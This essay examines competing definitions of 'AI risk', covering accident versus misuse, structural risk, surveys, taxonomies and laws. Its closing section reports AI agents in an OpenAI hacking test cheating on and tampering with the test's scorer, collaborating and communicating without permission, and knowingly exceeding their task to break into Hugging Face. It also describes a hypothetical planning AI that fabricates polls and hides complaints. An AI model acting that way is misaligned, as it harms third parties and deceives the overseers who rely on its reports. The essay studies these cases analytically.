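Other people have since reported the same thing. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, described it in a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a 2023 post by the machine learning researcher David Krueger. Byrnes distinguished two ways an AI system might kill everyone: the people who turned it on did not want that to happen, or they did. He found that ordinary people often feel sure he means the second, because the first sounds like strange science fiction and the second like something that could happen. He wrote that this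 continues even after he has insisted 25 times that he means the first. Another commenter called it a natural misconception that the main danger comes from bad actors using AI to do evil. He thought it came from those actors being unable to align the AI at all. Alice's guesses in the imagined dialogue about "accident risk" follow the same pattern.

Krueger thought that unless a speaker mentions structural risk, people will mistake the worry for either the film plot in which a machine becomes conscious and goes rogue, or "boring old robustness problems", meaning ordinary failures to cope with unusual conditions.

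These reports could all be accurate, because they are about different listeners. Someone who subscribes to a newsletter on AI alignment has probably often seen the phrase alongside arguments about systems with unwanted goals, and associates it with them. Someone hearing it for the first time has only the two words to go on, and thinks of a danger they already know, such as a criminal, a hostile government or the plot of a film. Most people at a talk at an alignment workshop might therefore understand the phrase in the narrow sense, while most people at a family dinner understand it differently.

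Shah's rule leads to different advice for these two audiences, and he said he was trying to reach the wider one. Readers of his newsletter may well have understood him. But if Barnett and Byrnes are right, the phrase "AI risk" on its own would mislead newcomers, many of whom would take "AI risk might be solved" to mean that the risk of terrorists using AI might be solved too.

But the newcomers' understanding doesn't support Wei Dai's sense either. People who think "AI risk" means villains with powerful software are using a different narrow sense, which leaves out the case that everyone in the thread considered central. That is a reason to explain the term to them, whichever definition the speaker prefers.

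All of this evidence is anecdotal and probably skewed, because people are more likely to remember conversations in which someone misunderstood them than ones that went smoothly. None of the participants said how many conversations they had in mind.

### Survey answers and lists of risks

AI Impacts also surveyed machine learning researchers in 2022, and two of its questions roughly match the broad and narrow definitions. It asked some respondents for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. It asked others for the probability that humans' inability to control future advanced AI systems would cause the same outcome. The median answer was 5% for the broader question and 10% for the narrower one.

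It would be inconsistent for one person to give both estimates. Every catastrophe caused by losing control of advanced AI is also a catastrophe caused by advances in AI, so the narrower probability can't be higher than the wider one. But different people gave the two answers. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and of the 738 researchers surveyed, 162 answered the narrower question and roughly 150 the wider one. Some of the difference could be chance, though this is less likely because a larger survey in 2023, with 2,778 respondents in total, produced the same two medians.

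Psychologists have long known that describing an event in more detail can make it seem more probable, because it becomes easier to imagine. The question about "inability to control" describes a specific way AI could cause catastrophe, while the one about "future AI advances" leaves respondents to think of their own. If that explains the results, many researchers who read the wider question did not add up all the routes to catastrophe. This matters to both sides of the thread, because a listener may not think of misuse, war or loss of control in particular, even when a broad term technically includes them all. Neither question contained the phrase "AI risk", though, so the results are evidence about the effect of wording and only indirectly about what the phrase means.

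Published lists of risks are better evidence of what people include when they write about AI risk at length. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) combined such lists into one database, which by March 2025 contained 1,612 risks from 65 classifications. The team recorded each risk as the original source presented it, including whether the harm was intentional.

| How the source presented the risk | Share of the 1,612 risks |
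|---|---|
| Intentional: an expected outcome of pursuing a goal | 34% |
| Unintentional: an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal | 35% |
| Other: the source did not clearly specify intent | 31% |

Deliberate harm is almost exactly as common in the database as unintentional harm, so "AI risk" in these classifications does not mean only accidents. Malicious actors and misuse appear in 71% of the documents, and failures and limitations of AI systems in 75%, so at least 46% cover both. Shah's central case, an AI system pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, appears in 48% of the documents and makes up 7% of the risks.

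The categories do not fully match the thread's, because Slattery and colleagues defined intent by what someone expected. Harm that a negligent company foresaw might therefore count as intentional in the database, though many engineers might call it an accident.

The numbers have other limits too. People who write a classification usually try to be complete, so their lists will be broader than what they have in mind when they use the phrase in passing. The shares are based on counts of entries, so they don't measure how probable or serious each risk is. Many entries are harms that neither Barnett nor Wei Dai was talking about, such as exposure to toxic content, which accounts for 8% of entries.

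Turchin and Denkenberger restricted their classification to global catastrophes, which is closer to the scale of harm in the thread. They called the field of AI risks diverse and argued that different kinds of catastrophe dominate at different levels of AI's power. They also described the paperclip maximiser and unemployment caused by robots as the "commonly discussed" cases. Their description also fits 2012, when specialists who listed the dangers included many but everyday discussion kept returning to one or two.

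### Official definitions

Governments have had to decide what counts as an AI risk because their officials write reports and laws that other people must apply. The International AI Safety Report 2026, the latest edition of the assessment led by Bengio, divides the risks from general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include loss of control as well as everyday unreliability, while systemic risks include effects on employment and on human autonomy. The report covers similar routes to harm to those in the broad sense of the term. Under Barnett's definition, only the malfunctions would be AI risks. The report is also much broader than Wei Dai's definition, which covers only existential harm and so excludes job losses.

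California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most advanced models, defines "catastrophic risk". It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
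- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The first item is mostly misuse, and the third is close to the narrow sense's central case. Because the law includes both, it resembles the broad sense. But it leaves out much of what Wei Dai wanted to add. Competition over AI could lead to a war without any model doing any of the three things, even if every product works as designed. People could also gradually adopt a mistaken moral view on the advice of their AI systems without any model doing those things, and without any single incident to point to. The law's threshold is also far below an existential catastrophe.

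The European Union's AI Act uses the corresponding term "systemic risk" for a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale. The definition does not depend on whether anybody intended the harm, and the Act's preamble mentions both deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act names four systemic risks in particular: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

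The Act therefore covers a broad range of causes, and a much broader range of severity than Wei Dai does, since a serious violation of fundamental rights can qualify without threatening humanity's future. The Act also uses "systemic" differently from the international report. The report uses the word only for risks other than malicious use and malfunctions, while the Act uses it for all of these.

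Each law defines a longer term instead of relying on the phrase "AI risk", so that companies and courts don't have to guess what the law covers.

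## Can technical accidents be separated from other risks?

Laws such as California's list the dangers they cover. Barnett's definition instead requires people to distinguish technical problems from philosophical ones, and accidents from other kinds of harm. Wei Dai thought any line between technical and philosophical problems would be arbitrary. Later critics have said much the same about the line between accidents and other harms.

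### What counts as technical

In the thread, Wei Dai wrote that technical and philosophical problems "blend into each other". He asked whether updateless decision theory, which he had proposed, is a technical or a philosophical advance. He also asked which kind of work it is to define the right utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for better outcomes) for a "Sovereign Singleton", an AI system that acts on its own judgement and has no rival strong enough to stop it. He then asked why anyone should be forced to answer such questions.

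Barnett agreed that the two kinds of problem blend, but put updateless decision theory "definitely on the technical side". Since his definition asks for clear and specific mathematics, this is easy to defend. In a standard puzzle, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it has predicted that you would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads. More familiar theories tell you to keep your money, since paying now gains you nothing. Updateless decision theory compares whole policies as they looked before the toss:

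Policy of paying: ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950

Policy of refusing: $0

The rule therefore recommends paying, and a programmer could turn it into code. Whether a rational person should hand over $100 after losing the toss is still a philosophical question, and people can accept all the arithmetic and still disagree about the answer.

Barnett did not say where the utility function belongs. Any utility function is a piece of mathematics, so it passes his test, but choosing the right one requires a view about what is good. Suppose designers conclude after long thought that only pleasure matters. They program this perfectly, and the AI system destroys everything else that people cared about. Barnett wanted to exclude philosophical failures, so presumably he would exclude this one. If the designers instead meant to include friendship and knowledge but left them out by oversight, the failure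 would be a wrongly specified objective, which is a standard example of a technical accident. The programs and the catastrophes could be identical in both cases, so an investigator would have to find out what the designers intended to tell them apart.

The definition works better for choosing research projects than for classifying dangers. It depends on how people state a problem, so a danger could become technical when somebody publishes a good mathematical model of it, even though the danger itself has not changed. This would matter little to Barnett's main worry, that people in the field waste time on vague philosophical questions. A researcher can look for precise problems, as he advised, without knowing which catastrophes to call technical.

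Wei Dai also remarked that even purely intentional risks might have technical solutions. Much of the agenda that Shah and colleagues set out in 2025 consists of such solutions. To prevent misuse, they would train models to refuse harmful requests, monitor how people use them, limit the most dangerous capabilities to vetted users and protect the models from theft. By contrast, some of their remedies for an AI system's honest mistakes are decisions for managers, such as releasing a system in stages or keeping it away from situations with extreme stakes. Much terrorism would therefore count as a technical risk if "technical" describes the remedy, but not if it describes the cause.

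A distinction can be useful even if some cases are borderline. A misplaced minus sign is a technical error on any reading, and a sincere mistake about ethics is not. How much the borderline cases matter depends on what a person is worried about. Someone who studies why image recognition fails in fog will rarely encounter them, but Wei Dai worries mostly about how AI systems and their users will reason about values, so much of his subject is borderline.

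### A wrong argument that people believe

In Wei Dai's messier variant of the mistaken moral view, an AI system makes a bad argument that persuades people to order terrible things. This case is hard to classify under either adjective, because every system obeys its orders and the people giving them mean well.

Whether anything technical went wrong depends on where the argument came from. Engineers may have rewarded the system during training for changing people's minds, which is a design fault. The system may have reasoned honestly and still reached a false conclusion, as human philosophers often do. Or a political movement may have asked it for the most persuasive case for its cause, which is closer to misuse. The same people could end up giving the same orders in all three cases.

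A scenario that Shah and colleagues call "paternalism" comes close to this. An AI system helping to plan a new city decides that every neighbourhood should have the same layout. It persuades the planners, fabricates polls showing public support and hides the complaints it receives. It is aware that most people would dislike the plan, but believes they would agree if they knew better. Shah and colleagues count this as misalignment, and suggest that training might occasionally have rewarded the system for changing people's minds.

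The fabricated polls and hidden complaints make the paternalism case easy to classify. Without them, the system would sincerely offer planners a bad argument, and the planners would accept it. Under the more precise of the paper's definitions, behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for reasons that lie in the system or its training and that the designers would not endorse. But the argument may convince the designers too, so that they endorse reasons they would have rejected before hearing it. The definition then gives no clear answer unless somebody decides which of their judgements counts.

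### Causes behind the last step

"Accidental" raises a different difficulty, because an event can be an accident and still have causes that better engineering alone would not remove. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrated this with the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit.

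Nobody wanted the pedestrian to die, so the crash was accidental in one ordinary sense. Whether the failure was technical is less clear. The car detected the victim, but its brake did not work because people had turned it off. More or better engineers might have helped, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that reducing such risks also means changing the pressures on engineers, usually through regulators, courts and liability law.

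They thought competition and technology affect each other. In the Uber case, competition shaped how people built and used an AI system. Technology can also change the situation in which people compete, as in their example of AI and nuclear deterrence. Their historical parallel was the European railway network before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but if this interpretation is right, they contributed to the war while working as designed.

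Such pressures are harder to relieve between countries because there is no authority above countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cited Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who knew well that autonomous weapons could cause accidents. He still thought the United States might adopt them if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe called structure a perspective to use alongside misuse and accidents. They compared it to asking why a slope became steep enough for an avalanche, rather than what set the avalanche off. The narrow definition can't separate accidents from structural risks, because many accidents, like Uber's, have structural causes as well. A race between developers could lead both to a technical accident and to a war that Barnett's term leaves out, and a single agreement to slow the race might prevent both.

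### Does "accident" excuse anyone?

In his 2023 post, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger went further. He thought that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. He expected people to deploy AI negligently, because he thought this happens by default with any technology that can seriously harm outsiders, unless regulation prevents it. Calling the resulting disaster an accident would, in his view, make it sound unpredictable, when the danger had been painfully obvious and people had not taken it seriously enough. He also objected to "misuse", because almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Most people are somewhat selfish, he wrote, and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit.

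The claim that the large majority of the risk is structural is hard to assess. If structure is a way of looking at risks, it can apply to every risk, and the question of what share is structural has no clear answer. But Krueger's complaint about the word "accident" does not depend on that share.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, had nearly the opposite association with the word. To him, an accident was a "painfully obvious risk that was not actually mitigated", which he thought was how industrial accidents usually happen. Another commenter pointed out that people in aviation call every such loss an accident, although aircraft engineers take the danger very seriously. Shah cited the Boeing crashes as accidents for which people blame the manufacturer. He thought "structural" was the more forgiving word, since it suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger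 called this a good point, but still worried that talk of accidents would lead people to think developers only needed to be more careful, and to overlook the incentives that push developers to be less cautious.

Steven Byrnes didn't see why calling something an accident should excuse anyone. He gave the example of a driver who takes a dare to keep his eyes closed for 20 seconds and accidentally drives through the front door of an IKEA. He also noted that President Carter's commission on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant assigned plenty of blame. Olivier Coutu replied that a child who breaks a vase and calls it an accident is hoping to escape blame. Byrnes thought the child was asking for less blame than a deliberate act would deserve, and that a parent who answers "you should have been more careful" has accepted that it was an accident. Their views ended up fairly close,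 but Coutu still thought people should avoid the word when they don't want to reduce blame at all, as with sloppy AI safety measures.

Byrnes still needed a word for catastrophes that nobody wants, because newcomers tend to think of catastrophes that somebody wants. Krueger replied that "a known side-effect is not an accident". A factory owner who pollutes a river does not want the fish to die, but few people would call the deaths accidental if the owner had read a report predicting them.

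These commenters were using at least three tests, which give different answers in the invented cases below.

| Case | Nobody wanted the outcome | The AI did something its designers did not want | Nobody foresaw the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cleaning robot breaks a vase in a way that surprises everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A company releases an AI system despite warnings that it may escape control, and it does | Yes | Yes | No |
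| Two countries' AI systems obey orders to win a war, and the fighting kills everyone, as advisers had feared | Yes | No | No |
| A terrorist group uses AI to build a weapon | No | No | No |

Byrnes himself gave the example of a war like the one in the third row. He called it neither misuse nor an accident in his sense, because both systems did what their designers intended, and he agreed with Krueger that accident and misuse do not cover all existential risk. Krueger thought the designers' intentions were less clear, since it would be odd to say they intended the outcome.

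Barnett can't have meant by "accidental" that nobody foresaw the danger. People in the field had been warning about misaligned AI for years, so if an accident had to be unforeseen, the narrow definition would exclude its central case. The definition needs one of the weaker tests, and either would do because "technical" already excludes the war. Krueger's point about listeners remains, since some of them may apply the strict test without saying so.

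Replacing the word "accident" has its own problems. One commenter proposed "gross negligence" or "recklessness" for catastrophic risk from misalignment. Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that a machine learning researcher who doesn't feel reckless at work would conclude that the warning was about somebody else. Bensinger himself objected to "accident" because it sounds minor, since people use it for breaking a plate.

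Bensinger also proposed a rule for mixed cases. He would count a catastrophe as an accident if someone tries to use AI to become a dictator but fails to align it. In his view, what the person wanted makes no difference if they are "completely unable to achieve that goal", and the outcome will look much like that of any other accident. The rule is clear when control fails at once, but less clear if the AI conquers the world as ordered and keeps the person in power for ten years before removing them.

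A rule like this helps anyone who has to add up probabilities. Suppose that accidents carry a 6% risk, misuse carries 4%, and half of the misuse figure comes from would-be dictators who lose control of the system. Adding the two gives 10%, but this counts the dictator cases twice. Counting them only as accidents gives 6% + 2% = 8%. For prevention, though, the rule leaves out the fact that either keeping the system out of the dictator's hands or aligning it with someone better would have prevented the disaster.

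### The wording of crash reports

In his exchange with Byrnes, Coutu wrote that people in road safety were giving up the word "accident" because it suggests that no one is to blame. Byrnes conceded that a Forbes article Coutu had linked to said so, but he trusted his own experience of the word more than a single sentence in it.

The nearest experimental evidence comes from *Does news coverage of traffic crashes affect perceived blame and preferred solutions?* (Goddard, Ralph and colleagues, 2019), which tested whether the wording of a news report changes whom readers blame for a crash and what they think should happen next. One change, quoted in Bloustein School's *Does news coverage of crashes affect perceived blame?* (2020), added the vehicle, turning "A pedestrian was hit and killed" into "A pedestrian was hit and killed by a car".

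*From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* (BikePGH, 2023), a tip sheet for journalists adapted from the experiment, says that better wording reduces blame for the victim by 30%. It adds that reports which connect one crash with others help readers see further causes and increase support for pavements, crossings and lower speed limits. It also advises against the word "accident", because a headline such as "Pedestrian killed in accident on Main Street" doesn't explain what happened. *Hey Reporters, Stop Blaming Crashes on the Victims* (Goddard, Ralph and colleagues, 2019) recommends checking whether there was a crossing nearby and including figures on local crashes, injuries or deaths.

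This gives Krueger some support, since small changes in wording do seem to shift blame. But the researchers changed several features of the reports, including whether they mentioned the car, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of replacing "accident" with "crash". It also measured how much readers blamed a pedestrian, whereas Krueger was worried about excuses for developers, and a catastrophe that kills everyone has no obvious counterpart to a pedestrian who crossed in the wrong place. The result for connected crashes fits the structural perspective better, because readers who learned that a crash was part of a pattern became more interested in changing the road.

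### Two later ways to divide the risks

Shah and colleagues sorted risks by what might prevent them. They first ask who, if anyone, has bad intent, because defending against a hostile person is very different from defending against a hostile AI system. The table adds how Barnett's definition classifies each of their four areas.

| Area | Main driver of the risk | Barnett's narrow sense |
|---|---|---|
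| Misuse | The user is an adversary | Not covered |
| Misalignment | The AI system is an adversary | Covered |
| Mistakes | The real world is complex | Covered |
| Structural risks | Incentives, culture and similar pressures | Covered only if a technical failure follows |

The narrow sense thus includes both mistakes and misalignment, which need different treatment. Shah and colleagues expected ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well for AI mistakes as it does for human error. They thought that severe harm from mistakes was much less likely than from misuse or misalignment, and left it out of the paper's scope. For misalignment, they wanted an aligned model and a second line of defence that treats the system like an untrusted insider at a company. They also set aside structural risks, because these often need new norms or institutions that a developer can't create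 alone. Their plan for technical work therefore leaves out mistakes, which Barnett wanted the term to cover, and includes misuse, which he wanted to exclude.

Some cases fall into more than one area. If a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help it escape, this is both misalignment and misuse, and the advice is to use the defences against both. The line between misalignment and a mistake can depend on what information the system had. An AI that jokes about death to a user at a funeral has made a mistake if nobody told it where the user was.

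A government that builds its own AI system to crush its opponents fits badly in any of the four areas. Misuse, in this scheme, means use that goes against the developer's intent, but here the government is the developer and the system does what it wants. Many people would still call this a central example of misuse.

A scheme from the same year does without fixed areas. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, described each risk along seven dimensions:

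- intent: whether somebody means to cause the harm;
- competency: whether the harm comes from something a model does well or from a failure;
- entity: whether it comes from humans, AI systems or both;
- polarity: whether one agent is involved or several;
- linearity: whether causes lead to the harm in a simple chain or through feedback and cascades;
- reach: whether the harm spreads to people outside the activity;
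- order: whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one.

In Chin's paper, the entity dimension has three possible answers and the other six dimensions have two each, which makes 192 combinations. An attack with a biological weapon, for example, is intentional, comes from humans and follows a simple chain of causes. The difference between accident and misuse belongs to the first dimension, while what other writers call structural risk belongs mostly to the fifth. A risk can therefore be both unintentional and structural, so there is no need to choose between the labels for a case like Uber's.

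The second dimension shows that "technical failure" is ambiguous. A model can cause harm by failing at something people want, as when a self-driving car misreads the road, or by succeeding at something they don't want, as when a misaligned system takes control of the world. The narrow definition is meant above all to cover the misaligned system, so "failure" has to include designers failing to give a system the goals they wanted. Listeners who think only of malfunctioning machines will miss this case.

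Even when two risks are easy to tell apart, people can't always reduce them separately. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argued that misaligned general AI could be catastrophic and that aligned general AI would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, since it would do what harmful people asked. They thought that alignment need not increase the risk of misuse in principle, but that many current techniques plausibly do. Suppose that better alignment cuts the risk of accidents from 10% to 5% but raises an independent risk of misuse from 10% to 13%. AI risk in the narrow sense would halve, while the total risk of accidents or misuse would fall only from 19% to about 17%.

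### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of their hacking ability. The harm was far from existential, so it was not "AI risk" as either side of the thread used the phrase. But investigators recorded in unusual detail what the people and the agents were trying to do, so the incident is a good test of whether technical accidents can be separated from other risks.

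No human wanted the attack, although OpenAI had asked the agents to break into practice targets in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no human directed the dangerous actions that followed.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on a total of six days that three investigators spent at OpenAI for METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, reported in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents had helped one another cheat on the test, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The motive they gave most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Deceiving humans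 rarely seemed to be a motive.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had already described the models as having no malicious intent. A Hugging Face employee who worked on that company's report likewise thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But the agents broke in on purpose, and some recognised that they were exceeding their task. One reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" before continuing, and a few others refused to take part.

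The programmer Simon Willison called the event an "accidental attack" in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which makes sense if "accidental" describes OpenAI's position and "attack" describes what the agents did. Shah and colleagues would class the episode as misalignment because the agents knowingly went against their developer's intent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reserves "accident" for harm that a system causes unknowingly, so its definition would exclude this episode. Byrnes would call it an accident because the designers never wanted the behaviour.

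OpenAI blamed both training and management. On the technical side, it identified four patterns in the agents' behaviour: cheating to earn reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting one another's goals. Training had reinforced some of the cheating. The test also gave agents no good way to give up. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed during the incident.

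The organisational failures were at least as clear. OpenAI had not applied its product safeguards to its internal tests. Software that monitors the agents' reasoning was not running on these tests, and OpenAI estimated that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. When the company later repeated such tests with the standard ChatGPT set-up and instructions, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

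The incident is hard to assign to one kind of failure. The agents would not have attacked Hugging Face if they had not been inclined to cheat, but even with that inclination they might not have got far under the usual safeguards. The narrow definition covers the incident because one of its causes was a technical failure, but the term "technical accident" does not convey how much depended on where managers had chosen to apply protections they already had.

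Krueger's objection applies here too. An internal team had noticed some of the agents' unauthorised behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the company as missing several warning signs and failing to act on them. OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, it should have responded faster to some early signals. Nobody seems to have predicted an attack on Hugging Face specifically. Whether the attack counts as an "accident" on the strictest reading depends on whether people must foresee the event itself or only the kind of danger.

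The evidence about the agents' motives is better than the evidence about the organisational causes. METR and Redwood examined about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had set. Their agreement with the company covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, but excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and the quality of its own investigation. The evidence about the missing safeguards and the warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, though a company has little reason to invent such failures. All the causes OpenAI listed were in its models, its tests and its own procedures. Neither inquiry aimed to determine whether competition with other developers had affected how much care OpenAI took. Early explanations of the Uber crash also focused on the machine, and only later investigations revealed the pressure on the engineers.
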